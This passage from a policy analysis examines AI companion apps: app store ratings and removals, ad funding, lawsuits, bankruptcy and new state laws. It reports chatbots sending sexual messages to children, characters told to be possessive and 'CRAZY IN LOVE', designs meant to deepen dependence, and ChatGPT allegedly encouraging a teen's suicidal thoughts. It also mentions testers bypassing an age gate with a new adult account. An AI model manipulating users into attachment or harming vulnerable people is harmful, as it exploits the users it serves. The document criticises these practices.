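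The two stores often gave the same app different age ratings. Of the 306 apps available in both, 106 were open to minors on Google Play but rated 17+ by Apple, and only four were the other way round.

Among Apple's listings, 132 moved to a lower age rating, including 57 that went from 17+ to 4+, and 120 moved to a higher one. Google Play had fewer changes, and most raised the rating, but Replika went from Mature 17+ to Teen.

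DeepSee sells advertisers help with screening apps, so it benefits if the stores' own ratings look unreliable. An app's name also doesn't prove that its chats are unsuitable for children. But two child-safety groups reached a similar conclusion, according to Engadget's *Inappropriate apps rated as safe for young children*. Working with a researcher for 24 hours, they found more than 200 apps, including AI girlfriend apps, with content or features that were worrying for their ratings of 4+, 9+ or 12+.

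Even an accurate age rating does little if a child can get around it. DeepSee's testers registered on Character.AI's Android app as someone under 18, and the app refused them open-ended chats. Within minutes, they got full access on the same phone by creating a new account with an adult's date of birth.

Stores can also lead vulnerable people to these apps. DeepSee found "mental health" unusually common in the titles of companion apps on Google Play and in their descriptions on the App Store. Someone who searches a store for help with depression may well find a companion app.

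### How Talkie left the App Store

Talkie is the largest companion app known to have been removed over its content. It had been available since June 2023, with one interruption.

The journalist Chen, in *Chinese-owned Character.ai rival vanishes from US App Store*, reported that first disappearance after the app had been missing for about six days. It was still on Google Play, and people who already had it on their iPhones could keep using it. Talkie told users that the cause was "technical reasons". Faisal (2026), in *Apple Pulls MiniMax's Talkie From the App Store After Child-Safety Investigation*, instead says that Apple removed the app in 2024 for objectionable user-created content and that MiniMax released a new version in 2025.

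The new version drew warnings too. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, warned in a guide that young people might come across unsuitable content on Talkie. By June 2026, the Herald Sun's *Inside the 'AI playground'* had described a character that played the user's mother with sexual overtones, and role-play about self-harm and sexual abuse. Talkie's developer didn't answer the newspaper's questions. The app was still in Apple's store months later.

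The Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) and The Bureau of Investigative Journalism then investigated Talkie together and published their findings on 25 November 2026. Parents in Australia and the United States told them they had found sexual and verbally abusive conversations between their children and the app's characters, according to Prokerala's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026). Faisal cites an eSafety Commissioner survey showing that around 50,000 Australian children aged 10 to 17 had used the app.

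By then both stores rated Talkie 18+, though DeepSee's July survey had found it rated Teen on Google Play. The Express Tribune's *Apple pulls MiniMax AI chatbot from App Store over child safety concerns* (2026), a Reuters story, says that users reported their own age when they signed up, so the rating relied on their honesty.

Citing company documents that the investigation obtained, Faisal also reports that MiniMax aimed to "continuously deepen emotional bonds" with users and told engineers to penalise chatbots in testing if they couldn't keep a conversation going. The company's published code included instructions for characters to be "close, protective, and possessive". People spent an average of more than 70 minutes a day on Talkie and Xingye.

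Reporters had found evidence of both sexual messages to children and a design meant to make users attached. Apple said it removed the app because of sexual content.

Apple removed Talkie after the reporters asked it for comment and before they published. Between 17 and 18 November, the app disappeared from all 51 national storefronts that carried it, according to CompanionHunt, which tracks these apps. Caixin's *MiniMax聊天应用因“色情内容”遭苹果下架* (2026) dates the removal to 26 November, but articles published on the 25th already mention it.

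Caixin reported on 27 November that Talkie was still available on Google Play. Anyone could also still use it on the web, and copies already on iPhones kept working. The removal made it harder for new users to start, but someone who already talked to a character every night could carry on as before. That spared them the sudden loss that GPT-4o's users complained of, but it did not reduce their attachment.

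### What the removal cost MiniMax

MiniMax's shares fell by about 7% in early trading on 23 November, five days after Talkie was removed and two days before the investigation came out. The fall should not be blamed on the app, because most AI shares in Hong Kong fell that morning, including a drop of nearly 7% for MiniMax's rival Zhipu, according to TMTPost's *港股人工智能股多数走弱，MINIMAX跌超7%*. MiniMax's shares had already dipped below their issue price in October. Neither The Express Tribune nor Caixin mentions the share price reacting to the removal.

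Investors had little reason to react, because MiniMax no longer depended on Talkie. The app and its Chinese counterpart brought in more than 60% of the company's revenue in 2024 and about 35% in the first nine months of 2025. MiniMax stopped publishing the figure in 2026, but Caixin reported in August that the company's revenue was running at $800 million a year. If the two apps still earn at their 2025 rate of about $25 million a year, they supply roughly 3% of that, and only part of their revenue comes through Apple's store.

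The same removal could have been a serious blow two years earlier, but the first one had no visible effect on the company's accounts. Talkie and Xingye earned almost as much in the first nine months of 2025 as in all of 2024. Monthly advertising revenue stayed at about $1.2 million, while monthly subscription revenue more than doubled. These totals include Xingye and every country where Talkie operated, so they could hide a loss of American iPhone users. Even so, a company looking back at 2024 would not conclude from these figures that removal was a disaster.

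The investigation may have caused MiniMax more trouble with its business partners, though over a different issue. Talkie had told users that their chats were private, while company patents described ways of training models on conversations like theirs. The design company Canva, which has a subsidiary that offers a MiniMax video model, said MiniMax had confirmed that its video models weren't trained on Talkie chats. Two other partners had publicly said that MiniMax's models were trained on such chats, but denied it and took the statements down when the ABC asked. Business customers can evidently react quickly when a companion app's problems, in this case with data, affect their own products.

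#### How much a store can deter

Removal by one store may not be enough to make a company change a profitable design. In the invented example, the clinging design earns $120 per user and the mild one earns $60. Suppose half the company's users come through Apple, and Apple is certain to remove the clinging design but allow the mild one. The clinging design would still earn $120 from each user in the other half, which is as much in total as the mild design would earn from everybody, so the company would gain nothing by switching.

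If Apple and Google always acted together, the company would expect to earn more from the mild design once it put the chance of removal above 50%. That assumes the stores act before the app has earned anything. Talkie had years of sales before they acted, so a real company could accept a higher chance of removal and still expect to earn more than it would from the mild design.

iPhone users may spend more than Android users, which would give Apple more power. If they supplied three quarters of the revenue, Apple alone could tip the decision, provided the company thought removal more than 67% likely.

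### Botify AI and Grok

Apple has also removed two Ex-Human apps, Photify AI and Botify AI, which hosts chatbot characters. Ex-Human sued. According to AppleInsider, the company alleges that Apple withheld $500,000 in revenue and removed the apps to protect its own image generator, Image Playground. Ex-Human says Apple's notice gave no detail beyond "dishonest or fraudulent activity".

AppleInsider thinks Apple probably removed the apps because of an MIT Technology Review article, which found Botify AI characters that claimed to be under 18 and offered sexual content. Some of these characters had been promoted on the front page and collected millions of likes. Ex-Human told the magazine that its moderation had failed to filter them out. AppleInsider's explanation is plausible, but it is an inference, and Apple's stated reason doesn't mention sex. Both apps were still on Google Play when the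 lawsuit was reported.

Apple treated Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, very differently. In 2025 xAI added animated companions to the Grok app. One, Ani, had instructions to act as the user's "CRAZY IN LOVE girlfriend" in a codependent relationship, with an "extremely jealous personality". 9to5Mac's *Grok may be breaking App Store rules with sexualized AI chatbots* reports that the journalist Casey Newton found Ani would readily describe sex with the user.

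The App Store listed Grok as suitable for twelve-year-olds. Apple's guidelines, which 9to5Mac quotes, forbid "overtly sexual or pornographic material". The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group, complained about the rating. It said that Ani became more explicit with use and that Grok didn't verify ages, according to Daily Citizen's *A.I. Company Releases Sexually-Explicit Chatbot*.

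In 2026 governments criticised Grok because people had used it to make sexualised images of women and children. AppleInsider points out that Apple left both Grok and Musk's social network X in the App Store. Grok had the kind of content that got Talkie removed, a lower age rating than Talkie and far more publicity.

Part of the explanation may be that Apple, according to AppleInsider, tolerates sexual material in apps that have another main purpose and restrict access to the material with suitable controls. Grok is mainly a general assistant, but its 12+ rating was not a suitable control. Apple may also have been reluctant to confront Musk, or it may have privately pressed xAI for changes.

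### Does Apple object to emotional dependence?

These cases can show whether Apple acts on sexual content and press reports but not on emotional dependence. Character.AI should be included because families had blamed deaths on users' attachment to it.

| App | What critics had reported | Apple's stated reason for removal | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, 2024 | Objectionable content made by users | Objectionable content made by users, according to Faisal | Removed; a new version appeared in 2025 |
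| Talkie, 2026 | Sexual and abusive messages to children; a design that deepens attachment | Sexual content | Removed worldwide |
| Botify AI and Photify AI | Sexual chats with characters claiming to be minors (on Botify AI) | "Dishonest or fraudulent activity", according to Ex-Human | Removed |
| Grok | Sexual chats and a possessive girlfriend character in an app rated 12+ | – | Stayed |
| Character.AI | Deaths that families attribute partly to attachment; sexual conversations with minors | – | Still in the store in July 2026 |

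The part about emotional dependence fits all five cases, since Apple never named it as a reason, even in November 2026, when reporters had documents showing that MiniMax deliberately pursued it. Character.AI received the worst publicity about attachment and stayed in the store. But five cases is a small sample, and all of them reached the news. Faisal mentions several companion apps that had left the App Store since mid-October 2026, and Apple could have had other reasons for those.

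Grok shows that sexual content and press coverage together aren't enough to make an app store act. The Herald Sun's article about Talkie wasn't enough either. The difference in November seems to have been that reporters put the findings to Apple, which then had to either remove the app or explain in print why it hadn't.

Complaints from users can also prompt Apple to act. In October 2025 it removed two dating-review apps, Tea Dating Advice and TeaOnHer, for breaking its rules on moderation and privacy. MacRumors' *Apple Removes Tea Dating Apps Over Privacy Violations and User Complaints* (2025) reports that Apple also cited an "excessive number of user complaints and negative reviews", including some about minors' personal information. Complaints are a sensible warning sign for most products, but they would rarely flag a companion app whose lonely users rate it highly.

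9to5Mac argued that correcting Grok's age rating would do nothing about young people's tendency to grow attached to such characters. Adults, too, can become dependent on an app that has an accurate 18+ rating and no sexual messages.

Even if Apple can't measure dependence, it could measure some of what encourages it. De Freitas and colleagues' audit of farewells needed only short chats and found large differences between apps. A store could run the same test on any companion app before approving it. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* similarly recommends that reviewers look for manipulation and emotional dependency, as well as at the topics companions will discuss.

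### What the stores earn from companion apps

App stores have a financial reason to leave companion chatbots alone, because they earn a commission on what users pay. Apple takes 30%, or 15% from developers in its small-business programme, according to a commenter in *Regarding the Unavailability of My Apps*, a 2026 thread on a forum for blind users of Apple products.

The stores' commission on a popular app is modest. Linky AI took in $700,000 in one month from in-app purchases across Apple's and Google's stores, according to Indicator, a publication about digital deception. At a 30% commission, the two companies would have shared $210,000. Users of Talkie and Xingye spent $7.6 million on subscriptions and purchases in the first nine months of 2025, so the stores' share can't have been much more than $2.3 million.

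Apple takes in hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so losing its commission on Talkie would have no noticeable effect on its accounts. One week of bad headlines about children could easily cost it more. The commission therefore gives Apple little reason to protect any single companion app. It better explains why a store doesn't search thousands of these apps for problems, since checking costs money, removals reduce income and a developer may sue.

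The commission also doesn't apply to most of Talkie's revenue, which comes from advertising. Apple takes a cut of what users buy in an app, but not of what advertisers pay to reach them. But Google also runs one of the main services that sell advertising space inside apps, so it can earn money when that service places an ad in a companion chat, even if the user never buys anything.

### How an ad ends up beside a chat

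Advertisers supplied most of Talkie and Xingye's revenue in 2024 and 2025, so advertisers acting together could hurt the business far more than Apple could. They have no such power over an app funded by subscriptions. Character.AI had no advertisers to lose in the months after Megan Garcia's lawsuit, because it only launched ads in mid-2025. The companies that then advertised on it either hadn't heard of the scandal or didn't mind.

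Many may not have known where their ads were going. People at a company that advertises in a newspaper choose the newspaper. Advertising inside phone apps is mostly automated:

1. A user opens a free app, which has an empty space on the screen.
2. Software acting for the app offers that space for sale in a message called a bid request, with some details about the app and the phone.
3. Buyers' software decides how much to offer, using rules that the advertiser or its agency set beforehand, such as a maximum price and the kind of person to reach.
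4. The highest bidder's ad appears, a fraction of a second after the user opened the app.

There are often more intermediaries between the advertiser and the app. MiniMax sells some of its ad space through a mediation platform, which offers each space to several advertising networks. A shoe company that paid to reach young women in Mexico may have bought space in Talkie even though nobody at the company had heard of the app.

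Ad buyers can set their software to avoid certain apps. According to PPC Land, they commonly rely on the store's age rating and the bundle ID, a short code that identifies the app. DeepSee found both unreliable for companion apps. An advertiser that avoids apps rated 17+ or Mature would still reach 60% of the listings in the survey, including Character.AI and Talkie on Google Play.

Some apps have bundle IDs that describe a different product. The bundle ID for CrushAI Chat, AI Girlfriend reads like that of a QR-code scanner, and the ID for a chatbot with 10 million downloads suggests a tool for downloading Facebook videos. This may not be deliberate, since a developer who turns an old app into a new one can end up keeping the old ID, but it misleads the buyer either way.

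An advertiser can instead block apps by name. By PPC Land's figures, the ten most popular companion apps account for about 44% of all companion app downloads, so blocking those ten would keep an advertiser out of a large part of the market. PPC Land considers blocking by name hopeless, because new companion apps appear constantly and 86% of those on Google Play have 100,000 downloads or fewer, but that seems too pessimistic given the share held by the top ten. Since January 2026, Google has let advertisers apply one block list to all their campaigns at once, though they have to set it up themselves.

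### What advertisers object to

DeepSee's chief executive, Rocky Moss, says the firm flags companion apps as a high risk for "brand suitability", the term for how likely an ad is to appear next to something that would embarrass the advertiser, such as sexual content beside a toy advert. A friendly conversation that lasts four hours because the user has stopped seeing friends is unlikely to embarrass the advertiser, to whom the user seems unusually attentive.

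PPC Land's account, written for ad buyers, doesn't name any advertiser that has left a companion product. Instead, it describes firms building new ways to place ads in chatbots. Kontext raised $10 million in April 2025 to place ads inside AI conversations, matched to what the user is discussing. Taboola, another ad company, began offering its own system to outside chatbot developers in June 2026. These firms serve chatbots of all kinds, and the research firm EMARKETER expects more than 80% of US spending on AI advertising in 2026 to go to ads next to AI content rather than inside chats. Still, free companion apps need the money because, according to PPC Land, well under 5% of companion users subscribe.

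Some advertisers have no reputation to protect. MiniMax sells "performance-based" advertising, which suits a small game studio that judges an app by how many downloads its ads there produce. Such a studio has little to fear from bad press, so it would probably keep advertising after a bank or a supermarket had left.

Companion apps also buy ads. Indicator reports that Linky advertises heavily on Meta's platforms, offering digital girlfriends that look like "a friend, colleague, or ex". Researchers at the University of Washington and Georgetown University found almost 150 ads on Meta for AI avatars that could resemble "someone you know" or "someone you shouldn't". Meta could refuse such ads. If an app loses many users early and has to keep replacing them, a refusal could hurt it more than losing any one company that advertises inside it.

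### What boycotts did to social networks

Advertisers have boycotted social networks several times, with mixed results.

In 2017 large companies stopped advertising on YouTube after journalists found their ads running beside extremist videos. Google responded by tightening its rules on which videos could carry ads. The complaint was specific, anyone could verify it with a screenshot, and YouTube could fix it without changing the rest of its business.

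In July 2020 more than 1,000 companies paused their advertising on Facebook over hate speech. Facebook changed some of its policies, but its revenue from July to September was 22% higher than a year earlier. Facebook had more than nine million advertisers, most of them small businesses with few other ways to reach customers as cheaply.

Twitter, later renamed X, lost far more after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. It had always depended on big brands, and many well-known ones left or cut back. Musk said in July 2023 that advertising revenue was down by about half. The company still didn't go back to its old moderation rules, so even a very expensive boycott doesn't guarantee that the owner will do what advertisers want.

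Companion apps look more like Facebook than like Twitter in this respect, because automated auctions quickly replace a buyer who leaves. Suppose five companies offer $5.00, $4.80, $4.60, $2.00 and $1.90 to show an ad a thousand times, and the winner pays what it offered. If the highest bidder leaves on principle, the app gets $4.80, a loss of 4%. The price falls to $2.00, a loss of 60%, only when the top three bidders have left. An app that gets 60% of its revenue from ads, as Talkie and Xingye did in 2025, would then lose 36% of its total revenue.

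Getting three rival companies to leave at the same time takes publicity and organisation, and a companion app gives campaigners little evidence to publicise. On YouTube, anybody could photograph the ad and the video together. A companion chat is private, so the person best placed to photograph it is the user, who may be fond of the character and embarrassed to be seen talking to it.

Ad networks could do more than advertisers, with less effort. A network can refuse to sell an app's ad space, which removes hundreds of advertisers at once, most of whom never learn that their ads appeared there. The network knows which app it is dealing with because it pays the developer. But it earns a share of every ad it places, and its own brand doesn't appear beside the chat, so it has less reason than advertisers to drop the app.

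## What lawsuits and legislation add

A court can make a company pay for harm even when its users, advertisers and app stores are all satisfied. The company owes the judgment however well its product sells, so these payments don't prove that markets punish bad products, though defenders of market feedback sometimes cite them as proof. In practice, law and market are harder to separate, because a lawsuit may drive investors away.

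### Garcia, Raine and the cases that followed

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in federal court in Florida in October 2024, after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that an emotionally manipulative, humanlike chatbot drew him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts, as Jones (2026) recounts in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*. In Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) said companies had designed their chatbots to hook children and linked children's emotional dependence to market dominance, which matches the critics' first premise that attachment raises revenue.

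Character.AI argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers what its chatbots write. In May 2025 the judge declined to treat that output as speech at that early stage of the case and let Garcia's claims about defective design go ahead. American courts hold companies liable for defective products far more readily than for words, so the ruling encouraged other families to sue.

No jury heard the case. According to Fortune (2026), Character.AI and Google agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle several families' suits, without disclosing terms or admitting liability. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court then dismissed Garcia's case but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case. According to Jones, the settled case ended in dismissal in October, the month Character.AI filed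 for bankruptcy.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in them, and that OpenAI weakened its safeguards to increase engagement. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that Adam had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. The case is ongoing.

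Three other families sued Character.AI and Google within two days in September 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children*, 2025). By early 2026, Character.AI had agreed to settle five cases (CNN, in Egypt Independent, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides*, 2026). The News International reports, in *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), that the company still faced private suits on 3 December.

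The suits did change products. Character.AI added pop-ups that direct users to mental health resources, and OpenAI announced parental controls soon after the Raines sued. Both changes respond to crises among young users, the kind of harm described in the complaints, but neither makes a chatbot less clingy.

### What regulators have done

A state attorney general doesn't need a bereaved family. Consumer-protection law generally lets the state sue over how a company designed or advertised a product without proving that it injured a particular person. JCOTS lists three such suits from 2026:

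- Kentucky sued Character.AI in January, alleging that "deceptive, addictive design loops" hook minors.
- Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May over a character called Emilie that presented itself as a "Doctor of Psychiatry".
- Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June, claiming that the company promotes ChatGPT in a way that makes people think it has clinical expertise.

Of the three cases, only Kentucky's concerns users' attachment to chatbots. The other two concern false impressions, which are easier to prove because a court can read the advert or the chat.

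In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, ordered Character.AI, OpenAI, Meta and other companies to explain how they check the safety of companion chatbots and what they do to limit children's use of them. Responding to such an inquiry takes a company little more than its lawyers' time, but through it the FTC can obtain internal research that customers and advertisers would never see.

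### How liability changes a company's sums

In the invented example, the clinging design brings in $60 more per user than the mild one and does $120 of harm, $72 to the user later and $48 to the family. If the company had to compensate everyone in full, it would earn nothing from the clinging design and would choose the mild one. This works even if everyone still likes the product, which is the great advantage of liability over direct feedback.

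But few injured people sue, and fewer win. If one harmed user in ten obtains full compensation, the company pays an average of $12 per user and keeps the clinging design. Courts would have to award more than $600 in each successful case, five times the harm, before the company would drop it. American courts can award punitive damages on top of compensation, partly because so few injured people are compensated.

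Deaths are different because a single claim can be very large. If, for illustration, each of Character.AI's five settlements cost $10 million, the $50 million total would equal about a year of the company's revenue at its 2025 pace. That would frighten any companion startup, but it would matter little to Google, which takes in roughly that much every hour.

### Harms that courts miss

Proving causation is the hardest part of most of these cases. The Raines have to show that ChatGPT contributed to their son's death, and OpenAI replies that he was already at risk. Both could be true, and the same doubt about causation will arise in cases involving most vulnerable users.

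Which cases reach court also depends on money. Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* describes an Orlando law firm that claimed a contingency fee from the pending settlement. Lawyers who work this way take a share of whatever the client wins, often about a third, so a grieving family can sue without paying in advance. But this arrangement rules out small claims, because the lawyer's share is too small to justify the work. A third of the later self's $72, for example, is $24. Class actions can pool small claims, but judges are wary of them when each person's story differs, and people lose touch with their friends for very different reasons.

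Some harms give no one a legal claim. A wife whose husband talks to a chatbot every evening, for example, would struggle to win damages for it.

Settlements hide much of what others could learn from lawsuits. A family may have good reasons to settle, such as privacy and quick payment. But other companies can't see what the harm cost the defendant, and without a trial, there is no verdict on whether the design was to blame. The May 2025 ruling remains one trial judge's preliminary view because no appeals court had the chance to review it in that case.

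### Injury claims in Character.AI's bankruptcy

Liability deters a company only if it expects to have money when the claim arrives. The News International reports $24.7 million in cash for Character.AI. Even with Disney's $20 million added, that is less than the company owes, before counting the costs of the case.

It is unclear what families with unpaid claims will get. Bot Mutiny found that early court filings didn't address how the lawsuits would be treated. Bankruptcy costs and lenders with collateral are normally paid first, and ordinary creditors, usually including people with injury claims, share what is left. If $30 million were left for $60 million in claims, a family owed $4 million would get $2 million.

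In July 2026, Character.AI and Google told judges in Colorado that they had signed settlements with minors there but were awaiting court approval, according to MLex's *Character Tech, Google settle Colorado suits over AI chatbots, parties tell court* (2026). If Character.AI still owed those children money when it filed for bankruptcy in October, they are now among the creditors waiting to be paid. Google can pay its own share, but how the two companies split the settlements isn't public.

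The sale could also let a new owner run the same characters without the company's existing liabilities. Character.AI is asking the court to let it sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Buyers pay more for assets without old debts attached, which helps creditors, but injured users may then have to seek compensation from the sale proceeds. One family's complaint, quoted by Bloomberg Law, alleges that those who made the service "walked away a billion dollars richer". Most of the money from Google's 2024 deal had evidently left the company long before the bankruptcy.

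Bankruptcy can also block state penalties. In the bankruptcy of the genetic-testing company 23andMe, the court ordered California to drop its claims for money but let it keep the rest of its case, according to a bulletin by the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026).

That leaves orders about what the company and its buyer may do. In October, a coalition of attorneys general told the court that any sale must deal with child safety, age checks and privacy (Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026)). A draft sale contract contained none of the nine conditions the states had set (Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026)). In November, the states asked the judge to exclude certain sensitive data, and models trained on it, from the sale. Jones points to a 2022 case in which the FTC made WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, destroy models built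 with data from children under 13. An order like that can hurt a company with no cash, because it removes the asset the buyer wants.

### The new rules

New York passed the first American law specifically on companion chatbots in 2025, and California followed with SB 243. JCOTS reports that 16 states had chatbot laws by the end of July 2026. Several states based their proposals on California's law. Congress has not passed a chatbot law, although the House has approved a bill that includes break reminders for minors.

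| Rule | What it requires | Whose costs it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| New York (2025) | "Reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts and self-harm | Users in crisis, and families who might lose them |
| California, SB 243 (2025) | Steps to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm; for known minors, no sexually explicit material, reminders that the chatbot isn't human, and a break reminder every three hours | Minors, and users in crisis |
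| Washington (2026) | No manipulative engagement features | Later selves, chiefly those of minors |
| Utah and Texas, app stores (2025) | Stores must check ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app | Minors and their parents |

SB 243 also lets injured people sue for at least $1,000 per violation. This partly solves the problem of small claims, since a user doesn't have to put a dollar value on lost sleep. But the user must still show an injury and a breach of the law, and SB 243 doesn't prohibit a chatbot from begging an adult not to leave.

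The app store laws are meant to help parents, who often don't know what their child is using. Like blocking an app on the phone, they would work better for a dedicated companion app than for ChatGPT. A federal judge blocked the Texas law on free-speech grounds in December 2025, shortly before it was due to take effect, and Texas appealed.

None of these laws does much for adults who are slowly losing touch with other people, or for their families. That is partly because a presidential order discouraged states from regulating AI but made an exception for child safety, which JCOTS says led several states to concentrate on minors. China's rules, which led at least two platforms to remove users' companions, go further.

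JCOTS also finds weaknesses in the state laws. Several advocacy groups withdrew their support for SB 243 after industry representatives won exemptions for products such as smart speakers and video games. Phrases such as "reasonable efforts" are vague, and attorneys general have too few staff to check compliance. The reminders that a chatbot isn't human seem especially weak, because the long-term users whom Eom and colleagues interviewed already knew that and kept using the chatbots.

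JCOTS's own recommendations would do more for a user's later self. JCOTS suggests that all chatbots let users leave without obstruction, show them how much time they have spent, and keep romantic features off until the user turns them on. Adults could still choose a romantic companion. A regulator could check whether chatbots let users leave by auditing how they respond to goodbyes, as De Freitas and colleagues did.

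### Approval before sale, and recall after it

In *From Bans to Recalls*, a Brookings Institution policy brief, Bernstein (2026) proposes regulating companion chatbots more like medicines. Before launch, a company would have to show that its chatbot has working guardrails, doesn't encourage excessive use and doesn't displace human relationships. After launch, it would report harms and patterns of use, such as the hours people spend with the chatbot. A regulator could order a recall, and the company could often comply through a software update, as carmakers now do for some faults.

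Like Peoples, Bernstein thinks no company can afford to give up addictive features first, so the rules have to bind them all. Bernstein also argues that a regulator would rarely need to use its power, because manufacturers of cars and medical devices usually recall faulty products voluntarily, knowing that the government could force them to.

On this view, bills that would ban companion chatbots for minors amount to recalls, since a company could return with a safer design. That is a generous reading of some bills, such as the GUARD Act in Congress, which would prohibit minors from using AI companions at all. Under that bill, a company could offer minors a redesigned product only if it were no longer an AI companion.

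The approval test would be difficult to run. Statisticians have a rule of thumb that if a trial of *n* people finds no cases of a harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. A company that tested its chatbot on 3,000 people and saw no serious harm could rule out only rates above roughly one in 1,000. At that rate, an app with ten million users could seriously harm 10,000 of them. To rule out rates above one in 100,000, the company would need 300,000 participants, followed for long enough for the harm to appear.

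Trials before launch could catch common problems, such as chatbots that make it hard to say goodbye, but rare harms would show up only after launch. The reporting rules may therefore be the most useful part of the proposal. Bernstein notes that companies already collect much of this information for their own purposes, so reporting it need not cost much.

### Speech, privacy and lost companions

The free-speech objection is more serious than Bernstein allows. The brief argues that courts have so far declined to protect companion chatbots' output as speech, and that design rules concern how a product works, regardless of its output. A jury's March 2026 verdict against Meta and YouTube over addictive design supports that approach. But the Garcia ruling was preliminary, and JCOTS points out that the First Amendment also protects a right to listen. Because flattery consists of words, a ban on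 chatbots flattering adults would be much harder to defend in court than a rule requiring a working exit button.

Privacy concerns are strongest for age checks. A company that must keep children out may ask everyone for an identity document or a face scan, and Character.AI's bankruptcy has shown how private data can end up in an auction. Bernstein argues that children's evasion of age checks is no reason to give up on them, but this doesn't address the privacy concerns of adults who won't hand over a passport to talk about loneliness. JCOTS's idea of safer defaults for everyone addresses those concerns better, because a company can switch off romance by default without knowing anyone's age, though adults who wanted it would still need an account.

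A recall would also take companions away from people whom they help, or who at least feel helped. Bernstein acknowledges that changes to companions have greatly distressed users and treats this as a reason to act before more people become attached. That argument is persuasive for new products, but it doesn't address people who have already talked to the same character for three years, and a recall could cause them the kind of grief that followed the retirement of GPT-4o. A regulator could reduce the damage by ordering companies to remove particular features, such as messages that make users feel guilty for saying goodbye, without changing the character's memories or personality.

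Companies might also move abroad. Bernstein would have Apple and Google remove apps that break the rules from their American stores, and compares this to how the United States uses payment companies to restrict online gambling. But people could still use Talkie on the web after it was removed from the App Store, so removing apps would deter casual users more than attached ones.

### When fear of the law moves the market

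Defenders of the market have a good reply to much of this, which is that lawsuits are slow but investors and insurers act on them years before a verdict. If an investor thinks a companion company has a 20% chance of losing a $100 million case, the company is worth $20 million less to that investor today. An insurer can raise its price at once, or demand safer design as a condition of cover. An app store may remove an app because it expects a new law. A few credible cases are then enough to make private companies do much of the policing that overstretched attorneys general can't.

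This is plausible, and the lawsuits may well have put off investors who could have rescued Character.AI, though its losses alone could have done that.

If the reply is right, it shows that part of the market's feedback depends on the law, which is not the conclusion defenders began with. An investor who leaves for fear of a verdict is reacting to a legal penalty. If the law were repealed, that part of the feedback would disappear and only the part due to reputation would remain. Fear of a verdict also covers only the harms that carry a legal threat, which so far are deaths and serious harm to children, not lost friendships.

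Investors can also push companies to put speed ahead of safety. The Raines allege that OpenAI's investors pressed the company to release GPT-4o early, and that this shortened its safety testing. No court has ruled on that claim, but investors do have an incentive to rush, because those who expect to sell within two years may not care about a verdict that is five years away.

Fear of lawsuits also gives a company a reason not to study its own users. An internal report showing that heavy users are unwell would help the company protect them, but it would also help a plaintiff's lawyer prove the company knew they were unwell. A duty to report harms, of the kind Bernstein and JCOTS both want, would weaken this reason.
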